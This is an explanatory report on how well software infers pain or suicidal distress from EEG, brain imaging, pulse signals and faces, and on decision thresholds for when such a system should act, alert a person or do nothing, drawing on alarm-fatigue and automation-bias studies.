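Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Since pain arises in the brain, an EEG signal might seem closer to the experience than sweat does. *EEG-Based Acute Pain Classification* (Mathrawala, Kurup and Lau, 2025) makes the most confident recent claim. It reports 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity and calls an EEG pain monitor "technically fit for continuous bedside use".

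Mathrawala and colleagues reused recordings from 52 healthy adults with an average age of 26. A laser had heated a small spot of skin in pulses lasting a thousandth of a second. For each participant, the original researchers had worked out which laser energies should produce pain ratings of 30, 50 and 70 out of 100. Mathrawala's team then trained software to tell the weakest pulses from the strongest.

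The researchers trained the software on 51 people, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every participant, so it was never tested on someone whose brain activity it had been trained on. This rules out a common fault, in which software recognises the person instead of the pain. Accuracy for individuals ranged from 81.5% to 96.3%.

The training labels are a bigger problem. Participants rated every pulse aloud, but the researchers trained the software on laser strength because ratings vary with attention and anxiety. They note that the same person can rate two identical pulses very differently. If those ratings reflect real differences in how much the pulses hurt, software that labels both pulses "high" gets the laser strength right but misses the difference in pain. The study is therefore better evidence about the brain's response to a harmful stimulus than about pain.

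It also lacks a true no-pain condition. The paper calls its lower class "low/no pain", but every recording in that class followed a laser pulse that should have produced a rating of about 30. The 92% specificity is therefore the share of weaker pulses that the software classified correctly. It can't predict how often a monitor would raise a false alarm while a patient was resting, coughing or worrying about a scan. Each four-second recording was also aligned with a pulse, and a bedside monitor would not have that timing information.

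The reported accuracy, sensitivity and specificity also can't all describe the same set of predictions. Accuracy is a weighted average of the other two, so it must lie between them, but the reported accuracy of 88.9% is slightly lower than both.

The bedside claim is based on a separate prototype. It used a 14-electrode consumer headset, the Emotiv EPOC X, instead of the 68-channel laboratory system, and ran a different model that the team had trained on pain ratings for another project. That model reached 94.2% accuracy in three live sessions totaling twelve minutes. The headset has no electrodes at the top of the head or just in front of and beside it, where the main study recorded its three most informative features. Mathrawala and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and say that models trained on healthy people may not work for sedated or older patients.

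The EEG study's regulatory argument is that its results exceed "the 85 % threshold recommended for FDA Class II physiologic monitors". The source cited is a guide to managing hospital alarms from ECRI, a patient-safety organisation that does not regulate devices. Class II is the FDA's middle risk category and has no general accuracy threshold. In the same month as the EEG study, the FDA (2025) issued an order creating a Class II category for software that assesses pain in adults who can't communicate. The order requires makers to show accuracy and repeatability against "a relevant clinical reference standard", but gives no percentage. A developer who puts 85% in a test plan has chosen that threshold and should be able to justify it.

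### Brain imaging signatures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) shows changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain, including deep areas where scalp electrodes pick up little. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues published a "neurologic signature" of pain, a map that assigns a weight to each part of the brain so that the weighted activity can be added up into one number. They tested it in four experiments with 114 healthy people. It separated painful heat from harmless warmth with sensitivity and specificity above 90%, and its response weakened when participants received remifentanil, the opioid used in the Lille surgery trial. They compared the signature with both the strength of the heat and the participants' own pain ratings, which are better labels than those in the EEG study. But all the pain was brief and caused in a laboratory.

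A 2016 experiment by Tim Salomons and colleagues showed that activity in the familiar "pain" areas on a brain scan is not proof of pain. Harmful stimuli activated much the same network of brain areas in two people who had been unable to feel pain since birth as in people who could feel it. The experiment did not test Wager's signature, which is more specific than a list of active areas.

A scanner is also impractical for continuous monitoring, since the patient has to lie still inside it. Implanted electrodes avoid that problem but require brain surgery. Light-based imaging, the method in the AI4Pain table, works from a headband but reaches only the outer layers of the brain.

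### Pulse signals from 21,514 hospital patients

In *Pain Reassessment from Pulse Waveforms with Language Model Explanations* (November 2026), Ding, Liu and Zhang matched 52,082 hospital patients' reports of whether they were in pain with the minute of pulse signal just before each report. They used no lasers or electric shocks. The records came from two American datasets: MIMIC-III, from intensive care, and MC-MED, from an emergency department. The team trained software on one dataset and tested it on the other.

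The team compared 27 methods by average precision, which is high when a method ranks recordings from patients in pain near the top. A random ranking would score about 0.61 in intensive care and 0.64 in emergency care, the proportions of reports that were of pain. The best methods reached 0.82 both from intensive to emergency care and the reverse, so something in the pulse signal carries over between the two.

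As yes-or-no decisions the results look weaker.

| | Mathrawala and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 52 healthy adults | 21,514 hospital patients |
| Source of pain | Laser pulses | Illness, injury and treatment |
| Label | Strength of the pulse | The patient's own report |
| Software must separate | Strong pulses from weak ones | Any pain from none |
| Test | One person left out at a time | Patients from the other dataset |
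| Sensitivity | 90% | 67% to 71% |
| Specificity | 92% | 64% to 71% |

The two studies used different signals and addressed different questions, so the gap between the columns does not measure how much performance an EEG monitor would lose on a ward. The right-hand column is the better guide to what a hospital could expect today, at least from a pulse sensor. In the pulse study's tests, 37% to 44% of the patients the software classified as having no pain had reported pain, so a nurse who skipped everyone in that group would miss many patients in pain.

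False alarms would also become more common in continuous use. More than 60% of the reports in these tests were of pain, as one would expect when staff ask sick people about it. If a monitor instead checked every minute and the patient was in pain for 10% of that time, only about one flag in five would be correct at 67% sensitivity and 71% specificity.

The most informative test used pairs of reports from the same patient, one of pain and one of no pain, up to four hours apart, so differences between people couldn't help the software. It scored the painful occasion higher about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That result depended on also giving the software an earlier pulse recording from the same patient. When the team withheld that recording from the software trained in intensive care, but still gave it the time of the earlier assessment, the figure fell to 53%. One minute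 of pulse signal from an unfamiliar patient therefore gives very little indication of whether that patient's pain has changed.

These pairs came from only 145 emergency patients and 72 in intensive care, because most patients had no suitable pair of opposite reports. The researchers also looked at the test data before deciding on their final way of choosing a method and threshold, and they describe the results as post hoc. Data from a new hospital would provide a cleaner test.

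The "language model explanations" in the title are short summaries of each estimate that a small model wrote for clinicians. After at most one revision, 94.7% passed automatic checks against the recorded data. A summary can accurately report a wrong estimate, so this figure doesn't show whether the patient was in pain.

### Why a ward is harder than a laboratory

A laboratory volunteer is usually healthy, still, unmedicated and fairly calm before the painful stimulus, so almost any reaction that follows is a reaction to it. In a patient on a ward, the same reaction has many possible causes.

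Drugs may be the hardest to deal with. Beta-blockers slow the heart, drugs that raise blood pressure narrow the vessels that a pulse sensor measures, and sedatives alter EEG. If a patient reports pain, receives morphine and then reports none, software that detects only the effects of morphine will appear to detect relief. Ding and colleagues could not fully separate the two, because the medication records did not show whether treatment was comparable at both reports. Their software did almost as well when the painful report came second (70%) as when it came first (73%). That makes a simple morphine effect less likely, although a dose wearing off could produce the same pattern.

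Surgery can confound pain measurements in the same way. Ding and colleagues describe an earlier study that compared recordings from 78 patients before an operation, when they had no pain, with recordings after it, when they had moderate to severe pain. A model could score well on that comparison by detecting the after-effects of anaesthesia or blood loss.

Illness also changes the signals that staff already watch. Mathrawala and colleagues cite a 2023 review that concluded that vital signs have little or no correlation with behavioural pain scores in critically ill adults. Fever, infection, anxiety or a visit from a relative can all raise the heart rate.

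Movement and poor contact spoil many recordings. Of the 92,587 pain reports that Ding and colleagues could match to a monitor, only 56% had a clean enough pulse signal to use, so a live system would have had no estimate for the rest. Some recordings that passed the quality check still gave the wrong pulse rate. When the team compared pulse and heart recordings for 33 assessments, four showed a pulse 46 to 82 beats a minute too slow, apparently because the software had missed beats. A controller that relied on those readings could respond to a slow heart rate that the patient did not have.

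Even the labels are less reliable on a ward. In the intensive-care training data, staff finished entering 26% of the pain reports more than an hour after the time written on the chart. If the charted time was a guess, the software may have learned to match the reported pain with signals from a different time.

### Grading pain is harder than detecting it

Detection only requires telling pain from no pain, and researchers often make this easier by comparing extremes. On BioVid, Patrick Thiam and colleagues reported in 2019 that software using bodily signals could tell the hottest stimulus from no painful heat about 84% of the time. Neighbouring temperatures are harder to tell apart because they produce much more similar responses. The EEG study avoided this difficulty by discarding every pulse of medium strength, though a nurse deciding on a dose most often has to judge medium pain.

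The labels also get worse as the categories get finer. Two patients can agree that they hurt but rate the same sensation 4 and 7. Hospitals also record pain differently. One dataset in the pulse study used words such as "mild", and the other used numbers. Ding and colleagues did not assume that the two scales matched, so they reduced both to pain or no pain. In an exploratory analysis, they also tested whether models trained only to detect pain could distinguish no pain from at least moderate pain, and average precision was between 0.56 and 0.63. The mix of patients was different in that analysis, so the drop from 0.82 can't be attributed to severity alone, but the result doesn't support using the scores to set a dose.

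Locating pain is even harder than detecting it. *An Exploratory Analysis of Pain Localization via Explainable Computational Modeling* (Kyprakis, Gkikas and colleagues, 2026) used wearable sensor recordings from AI4Pain to distinguish between no pain, arm pain and hand pain. The best model scored 0.815 for detecting pain and 0.552 for locating it on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. The detection score overstates the model's ability, because two-thirds of the recordings were painful and a program that always answered "pain" would score 0.80. Working back from the published results gives a sensitivity of about 76% and a specificity of about 78%, which is a real but moderate ability to detect pain. The model's ability to locate pain was close to chance. The researchers suggest that sweating and heart rate respond similarly wherever pain starts, so better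 software may not help.

### Testing on people with dementia

The FDA created its new device category for PainChek, an Australian app. Brett and Severn, who reviewed the app for Canada's health-technology agency, point out that it automates only part of the assessment. It analyses the face through a phone camera, and a carer answers yes-or-no questions about other signs of pain.

PainChek's support page *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices* describes at length the main American trial, which took place in five nursing homes. The 103 residents in the main analysis had moderate to severe dementia and could not reliably report their own pain. Two raters assessed each resident at the same time, one with the app and one with the Abbey Pain Scale, and neither saw the other's score. They assessed each resident at rest and after movement, so they were rating whatever pain the resident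 already had.

| Category on the Abbey scale | App agreed | Target set in advance | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pain | 92.6% | Lower confidence limit above 85% | Met |
| Mild | 69.1% | Lower confidence limit above 73% | Missed |
| Moderate | 75.0% | Estimate above 73% | Met |
| Severe | 83.3% | Estimate above 73% | Met |

The 85% threshold applies to only one category in one trial. The targets for moderate and severe pain were also easier to meet, because meeting them did not depend on the uncertainty in the estimate. For severe pain, the confidence interval ran from 66.7% to 100%.

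Someone reading the app's screen needs to know how often a given result is right. *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) reports predictive values from the same trial: 75.5% for no pain, 89% for mild, 82.8% for moderate and 38.3% for severe. When the app's result was "no pain", the Abbey rater saw some pain about a quarter of the time, and most "severe" results did not match the Abbey rating. Mak and colleagues attribute the low figure for severe pain to how few severe cases there were.

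The app was also inconsistent when it assessed the same resident twice. It chose the same pain category both times in only 66.7% of cases, and in only 25% for severe pain. On a consistency measure where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.73 and the Abbey scale scored 0.59. The app may therefore be more consistent than the Abbey scale, and some of its apparent errors could be the Abbey rater's. The residents couldn't report their own pain, so no one can tell which errors those are.

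This is reasonable evidence for an app that prompts a nurse to look again, and the FDA approved it for roughly that purpose. In its order, the FDA describes the software as an aid that staff should interpret alongside all other clinical information, and limits the category to conscious adults, which excludes infants and deeply sedated patients. Ding and colleagues also write that using pulse software on patients who can't report their pain would first require a separately justified reference.

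### Who the errors fall on

Few pain studies report errors by group. Gkikas and colleagues could not report them for faces because the AI4Pain videos have no official demographic labels. The EEG volunteers were nearly all young adults. Ding and colleagues list their patients' recorded race and ethnicity but give accuracy only for each test population as a whole. With thousands of patients, they are better placed than most to report it by group.

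PainChek states that age, gender, race and ethnicity did not affect its results. But it acknowledges that the residents in its trial were less diverse than the American population, and it relies partly on other published research to argue that core facial expressions of pain are the same across racial groups. With 103 residents, the trial could easily have missed a serious difference in a small group. It also excluded anyone who could not fully move their face, for instance after facial palsy, so its results don't apply to them.

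Babak Taati and colleagues found in 2019 that standard software for locating facial features worked less well on older adults with dementia than on those without it. A pain detector for people with dementia that was built on such software would start with poorer measurements of their faces.

Labels can introduce a different kind of unfairness. Mathrawala and colleagues cite American prescribing guidance that acknowledges Black and Hispanic patients are less likely to receive pain relief, and receive lower doses when doctors prescribe opioids. A developer who used past doses as a measure of past pain would train the software to underestimate these patients' pain. Patients' own reports avoid that error but are missing for everyone who cannot speak.

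## Work out how sure the system must be before it acts

Doctors often must decide whether to treat a patient before they are certain of the diagnosis. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. Their method also suits a machine that infers pain or distress, because the method requires only a probability and a judgement of how much good or harm the action would do.

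### The treatment threshold

The person is either in the state or not, and the system either acts or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, explain how Pauker and Kassirer reduced these to two quantities:

- The benefit, B, is how much better off a person in the state is if the system acts than if it does nothing.
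- The harm, H, is how much worse off a person who is not in the state is if the system acts.

Let p be the probability that the person is in the state. On average, acting gains pB from true cases and loses (1 − p)H on false ones. It beats doing nothing when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which rearranges to:

p > H ÷ (B + H)

Suppose that relieving real pain is worth 10 units and a needless dose does 5 units of harm. The threshold is then 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. If a needless dose did 90 units of harm, the threshold would be 90%. Only the ratio of benefit to harm matters, so nobody has to define a unit. In the earlier example of a pulse monitor that checked a ward patient every minute, about one flag in five was correct, which is too few to justify giving a drug when the threshold is 33%.

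The probability and the benefit must refer to the same thing. Djulbegovic and colleagues illustrate this with a trial of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, in patients who had already had one. Without the drug, 7.1% had another clot. The drug cut that risk by 81%, but added a 4.8% risk of bleeding. If the disease is defined as "another clot", multiplying the benefit by the 7.1% chance of a clot counts that chance twice and gives a threshold of 83%. Counting it once gives 5.9%. The same mistake is easy to make with suicide. If software estimates the probability of a suicide attempt, B has to be the benefit to someone who would otherwise make one, not the average benefit to everyone with suicidal thoughts.

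### Adding a human

A system usually has other options besides acting and doing nothing. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing the patient first. This produces two thresholds, one for testing and a higher one for treating without a test. Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied similar reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that estimated the probability that someone reading an email wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user or opened the calendar.

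For a system that infers pain or distress, the middle option is usually to alert a nurse, an anaesthetist or a reviewer. Its value depends on four more numbers:

- s is the probability that the human responds correctly to a true case.
- d is the fraction of the benefit that remains after the delay.
- f is the probability that the human wrongly acts on a false case.
- c is the cost of the alert itself, such as the nurse's time.

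The average values of the two options are:

acting alone = pB − (1 − p)H

alerting = psdB − (1 − p)fH − c

Acting alone is therefore better when:

pB(1 − sd) + c > (1 − p)(1 − f)H

The left side is the benefit lost when the human misses an alert or responds late, plus the burden of the alert itself. The right side is the harm the human prevents by dismissing false alarms.

With B = 10, H = 5, p = 0.6, s = 0.9, f = 0.1 and c = 0.1, the better option depends on how quickly the human responds. If a quick response preserves 95% of the benefit, the left side is 0.97 and the right side is 1.8, so alerting is better, even though a p of 60% is well above the 33% threshold for acting rather than doing nothing. If a slow response preserves only 30% of the benefit, the left side rises to 4.48 and acting alone is better. The two options are equally good when about 80% of the benefit remains.

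With the other values unchanged, the best choice at each level of p is:

| Benefit left after the delay | Do nothing | Alert a human | Act alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | Below 7% | 7% to 74% | Above 74% |
| 30% | Below 19% | 19% to 37% | Above 37% |
| 10% | Below 33% | Never | Above 33% |

The faster and more accurately a human can respond to an alert, the surer the system must be before it acts alone. If the human responded instantly and was never wrong, the system would have to be 98% sure, and the only reason to act alone would be to avoid sending an alert.

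Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, derive a similar rule for voice assistants that must either carry out a command or check with the user. In their example, if a question always settles the matter, the assistant needs 85% confidence to take a reversible action and 97% to take an irreversible one whose errors are ten times as bad. The required confidence falls if users sometimes don't answer. The team also tested a separate decision step on recorded audio. This step cut the share of overheard speech that the assistant acted on from 41% to between 7% and 10%. The assistant still carried out 83% to 85% of valid requests, provided that users answered its questions successfully.

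Simpler rules ignore what can go wrong after a machine hands a decision to a person. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets how confident a robot must be to act by comparing how bad an error would be with how bad a handover would be. When errors do little harm, the robot should act on every prediction. When an error is 20 times as bad as a handover, it should hand over most of the uncertain ones. The paper acknowledges that it leaves out problems after the handover. In the worked example, a slow response from the person alone reversed the answer.

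### When the state is rare

At the 0.15% base rate taken from OpenAI's October 2025 estimate, only 2.3% of the flags in the earlier chatbot example were correct. A much better detector, with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, would do the following among a million users:

- Of the 1,500 users in the state, it would flag 1,425.
- Of the 998,500 users not in the state, it would flag 9,985.

Only 12.5% of the system's flags would be correct. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would cut the false flags to about 1,000 and make about 59% of flags correct.

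With B = 10 and H = 5, acting on every flag from the 99% detector would do more harm than good, because 12.5% is below the 33% threshold. But the detector is good enough to alert a human who responds quickly, which requires only 7%. Alerting would still be the better choice at 59%.

This depends on the reviewers keeping up. For every 100 million users, the 99% detector would produce 1.14 million flags a week. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the messages it reviews. If only 30% of the benefit remained by the time a reviewer responded, a flag would need at least a 19% chance of being correct to be worth sending, and the 99% detector would be too weak even for alerts.

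A designer can also work backwards from the base rate to the detector. The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), or how many times more often the detector flags a true case than a non-case. Acting on the flags beats doing nothing when:

likelihood ratio > (H ÷ B) × (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

At a base rate of 0.15%, with B = 10 and H = 5, the ratio has to exceed 333. The 99% detector has a ratio of 95. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal and colleagues found pooled ratios of only 6.5 to 9.9. They also calculated what a ratio of 10 would achieve in different populations over a year:

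| Outcome and population | Base rate | Correct flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Only the last group clears the 33% threshold.

Raising specificity can mean missing many more true cases. *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* reports results for a model applied to 7,560 patients with multiple sclerosis, 52 of whom later showed suicidal behaviour. The model identified 12 of the 52 at 95% specificity but only one at 99%, where it still produced 75 false flags.

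### How firm the 0.15% is

In its footnote on false positives, OpenAI compares finding these conversations to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The same difficulty affects the 0.15% estimate, because OpenAI has to find the conversations before it can count them.

Suppose that OpenAI's method of counting finds 95% of users in the state but also wrongly counts one in a thousand of the others. A measured rate of 0.15% would correspond to a true rate of about 0.05%, and the share of the 99% detector's flags that are correct would fall from 12.5% to less than 5%. In its post, OpenAI gives no error rate for its count, but it warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the results and that its estimates "may change materially".

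The estimate also describes conversations that indicate "potential" planning or intent, not confirmed intent. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* dropped that qualifier and reported that 0.15% of users "express suicidal intent". Counting suicidal users who never mention it would raise the rate, but a detector that only reads text could not find them.

The base rate also depends on what the detector looks for and whether it counts users or messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. A designer building a detector for single messages therefore can't use the 0.15% figure, which counts users over a week.

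### How many false flags are acceptable

Spittal and colleagues conclude that algorithms for predicting suicide are too inaccurate to use for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, object to judging such models by their share of correct flags without considering what happens to the people flagged. Fazel helped develop one of these models. They cite an analysis of American primary care in which a safety plan and follow-up calls would be cost-effective if only 0.8% of flags were followed by a suicide attempt. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, needed 1.7%. Under the threshold formula, 0.8% means that helping one true case is worth about 124 times the cost of including one false case.

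*Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* reports that flagging the 5% of patients a model ranks at highest risk would identify 45% of the patients who died by suicide over 180 days, but only about 1.6% of the flags would be correct. Flagging the top 20% would identify 91%, with about 0.8% of flags correct.

Spittal and colleagues reply that a strict cut-off usually misses more than half of the true cases, and that hospitals can offer effective aftercare to everyone they treat for self-harm. The threshold formula supports offering it to all these patients. About 16% harm themselves again within a year, and even those an algorithm marked as low risk would have a risk of about 4% or more. If the 1.7% threshold from primary care is roughly right for these patients too, the hospital should offer them all therapy and does not need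 the algorithm. In primary care, where the risk is much lower, a flag can help decide whom to call.

Neither side's figures justify a more drastic response. A needless police visit could do much more harm than a needless phone call, which does little, and H would have to reflect that.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The formulas assume that p is calibrated. If software gives a probability of 60% for people who turn out to be in the state only 20% of the time, a designer using B = 10 and H = 5 would expect to gain 4 units per action but would actually lose 2. Seyedsalehi and Fazel write that suicide researchers have almost entirely overlooked calibration, even though two models that rank patients equally well can differ greatly in how well calibrated they are.

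Calibration also depends on the labels. If observers supplied them, a well-calibrated 60% is the probability that an observer would call the person distressed.

The share of correct flags is also an average, so it shouldn't be used as p for each person. Suppose software flags 1,000 people, and 500 of them have a 90% chance of being in the state while the other 500 have a 10% chance. Half of the flags are correct, which is above the 33% threshold, but the system should act on only the first 500 people. This is one reason Seyedsalehi and Fazel want models to report a probability for each patient instead of sorting patients into high and low risk.

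An estimate can also be too confident because it covers only part of the question. Latif and colleagues point out that a voice assistant must have recognised the words correctly, the speaker must be authorised, and the speaker must have been addressing the assistant. If these conditions are independent and each is 95% likely, the chance that all three hold is 86%. Similarly, a message about suicide justifies contacting a relative only if the software has interpreted it correctly, the writer is describing themselves, and the danger is current.

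### Many decisions about one person

Each formula covers a single decision, but a monitor may make thousands about the same person. If its errors were independent, a detector with 99% specificity per week would flag 41% of never-suicidal users at least once over a year. With 99.9% specificity, it would flag 5%. The errors probably aren't independent, so a crime novelist might be flagged every week while most people never are. In that case, H should include the effect of being flagged repeatedly.

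An action can also become more harmful when it is repeated. A second needless dose of an opioid is more dangerous than the first if the first is still in the body, so a controller that uses the same H for every dose will underestimate the risk.

Repeated observation can also help. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* notes that a message may seem harmless by itself but form part of a worrying pattern within or across conversations. A system that judges each message separately misses that pattern. A system can also wait for more evidence. In Latif and colleagues' model, an assistant should keep listening while the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the delay. A pain monitor could use the same rule to decide whether to wait for another minute of signal.

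### Harms that can't be undone

Latif and colleagues weigh irreversible harm more heavily, but a sufficiently confident system may still act. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is stricter. It requires human approval for any irreversible action by an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks such as sending emails or making purchases), however confident the agent is. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) suggests that researchers study checks that would be mandatory for high-stakes actions, however accurate the system is estimated to be.

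The stricter rule makes sense because designers can misjudge p and H. Even if they notice the mistake, they can correct it only when the action is reversible. For example, a nurse can turn down an infusion, but once a relative has read a message about a suicide risk, no one can undo that.

But failing to act can also be irreversible. If a driver loses consciousness at speed, the driver could die while the system waits for a human to approve braking. Requiring approval therefore makes sense when the action would still do most of its good after a delay, as a message to a relative might if the danger is days away. When delay is dangerous, the designer should first look for a less permanent action, such as slowing the car.

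### Who decides what the outcomes are worth

Measurement alone cannot determine B and H, because people disagree about how bad each outcome is. The 5.9% threshold in the rivaroxaban example is for a patient who considers a bleed as bad as a clot. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite research in which some patients would accept 22 extra bleeds to avoid one clot, and for them the threshold falls to 0.3%. A doctor who applied 5.9% to everyone would withhold the drug from patients who, by their own values, should take it.

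A user can sometimes set the values. LookOut let people enter their own utilities or choose the two thresholds directly. An anaesthetised patient can't do this during surgery, but a doctor could ask beforehand whether the patient worries more about pain or opioid side effects. Clinicians also have good reasons to vary the threshold. Seyedsalehi and Fazel suggest that a doctor might require a higher estimated risk before referring or admitting a patient with strong social support.

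Operators often decide for all users how much each outcome matters. In 2025 OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said that the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. In effect, OpenAI had decided that the harm to privacy outweighed the benefit of police involvement, even when the user really was at risk. A bereaved family might disagree, and so might a user whom the police had once visited.

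A single accuracy figure is therefore not enough to decide whether a system may act. The detector with 99% specificity could reasonably switch a distressed user to a more careful chatbot model, because a needless switch does almost no harm. With the values used here, it should not message that user's relative without review. A supplier can measure sensitivity and specificity, but whoever approves the system must also know the base rate where it will run, justify B and H for each action, and find out how well a human would respond instead.

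## Decide between alerting a person and acting automatically

A nurse or reviewer who responds to an alert serves as a second test, and like the detector, that person misses some true cases and accepts some false ones. Few researchers have measured how staff respond to machines that infer pain or distress, so most of the figures come from heart monitors and diagnostic software. They show that staff both ignore correct outputs and act on incorrect ones.

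### How staff respond to alarms

Alarm fatigue is the loss of responsiveness from hearing too many alarms that need no action. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded all 2,558,760 monitor alarms for 461 patients in five San Francisco intensive care units over 31 days. Most were silent messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the heart rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false; a patient brushing their teeth, for example, could set off an alarm for a stopped heart.

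A correct alarm may also need no response. Of the 168 alarms that correctly identified a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat. A pain monitor could have the same problem with a patient who winces for ten seconds while turning over.

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* describes how researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia used video cameras to time 36 nurses' responses to alarms from 40 children's monitors. Only 1.0% of alarms on the general ward needed action, compared with 12.9% in intensive care. When no clinician was in the room, a nurse took a median of 9.8 minutes to enter or look through the window on the ward, and 3.3 minutes in intensive care. Nurses also responded more slowly after many alarms that needed no action. In intensive care, the estimated response time was 2.8 minutes after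 fewer than 30 such alarms in two hours, and 8.5 minutes after 80 or more.

In a larger study at the same hospital, however, the number of useless alarms in the previous two hours did not affect how quickly nurses responded (Healio, *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition*, 2017). Monitors on 100 children produced 11,745 alarms, of which 50 needed action. The median response time was 10.4 minutes, but nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, so they seem to have been judging which alarms mattered. Workload may explain part of the earlier result, because the smaller study could not adjust for it. In the larger study, nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, and those with more than two took 10.6 minutes.

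Staff would probably take as long to answer an alert about pain as they take to answer ordinary alarms. In the worked example with a 60% chance of pain, acting automatically was the better choice when the delay left only 30% of the benefit. A designer therefore needs response times from the ward where the system will run.

Many alarms get no response. Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, observed two intensive care units in Israel and counted even a glance at the monitor as a response. Staff in the adult unit responded to 50% of monitor alarms, even after the researchers excluded those they judged irrelevant. Training nurses to set the alarm limits did not change that figure. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reports that staff in some of the hospitals it reviewed turned alarms off altogether.

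A short delay before an alarm sounds can prevent many useless alarms. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026) counted 565,413 alarms from 49 newborns in Nairobi, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. They cite earlier work in which a 15-second delay cut the number of alarms by 70%. A pain monitor can usually wait that long before alerting someone.

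### What wrong advice does to clinicians

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest measured effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3%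 and 45.5%.

Training in the weaknesses of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. A newer model than the GPT-4o used in the trial would make fewer errors, but the trial measured how doctors respond to errors when they occur.

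One remedy is for the software to stay silent when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 American clinicians, who chose treatments for hospital patients with severe breathlessness. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned them either to see every prediction or to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the unreliable ones. The results below are for those unreliable predictions, about nine in ten of which were wrong.

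| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought needless treatment back to normal, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they had without AI, even though each had ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction was not an opinion. Nurses might similarly take a blank pain monitor to mean that the patient is comfortable. The study used written cases in an online survey, and the researchers disclose a fault in case selection that they found after collecting the data, so the exact percentages warrant some caution.

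Other experiments find smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimate before they saw the AI's. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a treatment-relevant cut-off 67 times, and 38 of those switches were from right to wrong. Those 38 are about 7% of all assessments, but the figure isn't comparable with the mammogram results because the total includes assessments in which the AI was right. Time pressure made the errors larger but no more frequent. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did a task from their own job than when paid online workers did an unfamiliar one.

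People also reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), samples from the US Military Academy and the general public both rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Someone who measures only automation bias will therefore miss the cases where a person wrongly rejects the machine's advice.

### When the human and the machine make the same mistake

A second test adds most when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how much doctors' errors overlap with an AI assistant's. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI listened to all of them, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong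 diagnosis in 57% of cases if they could see its suggestion and in 40% if they couldn't.

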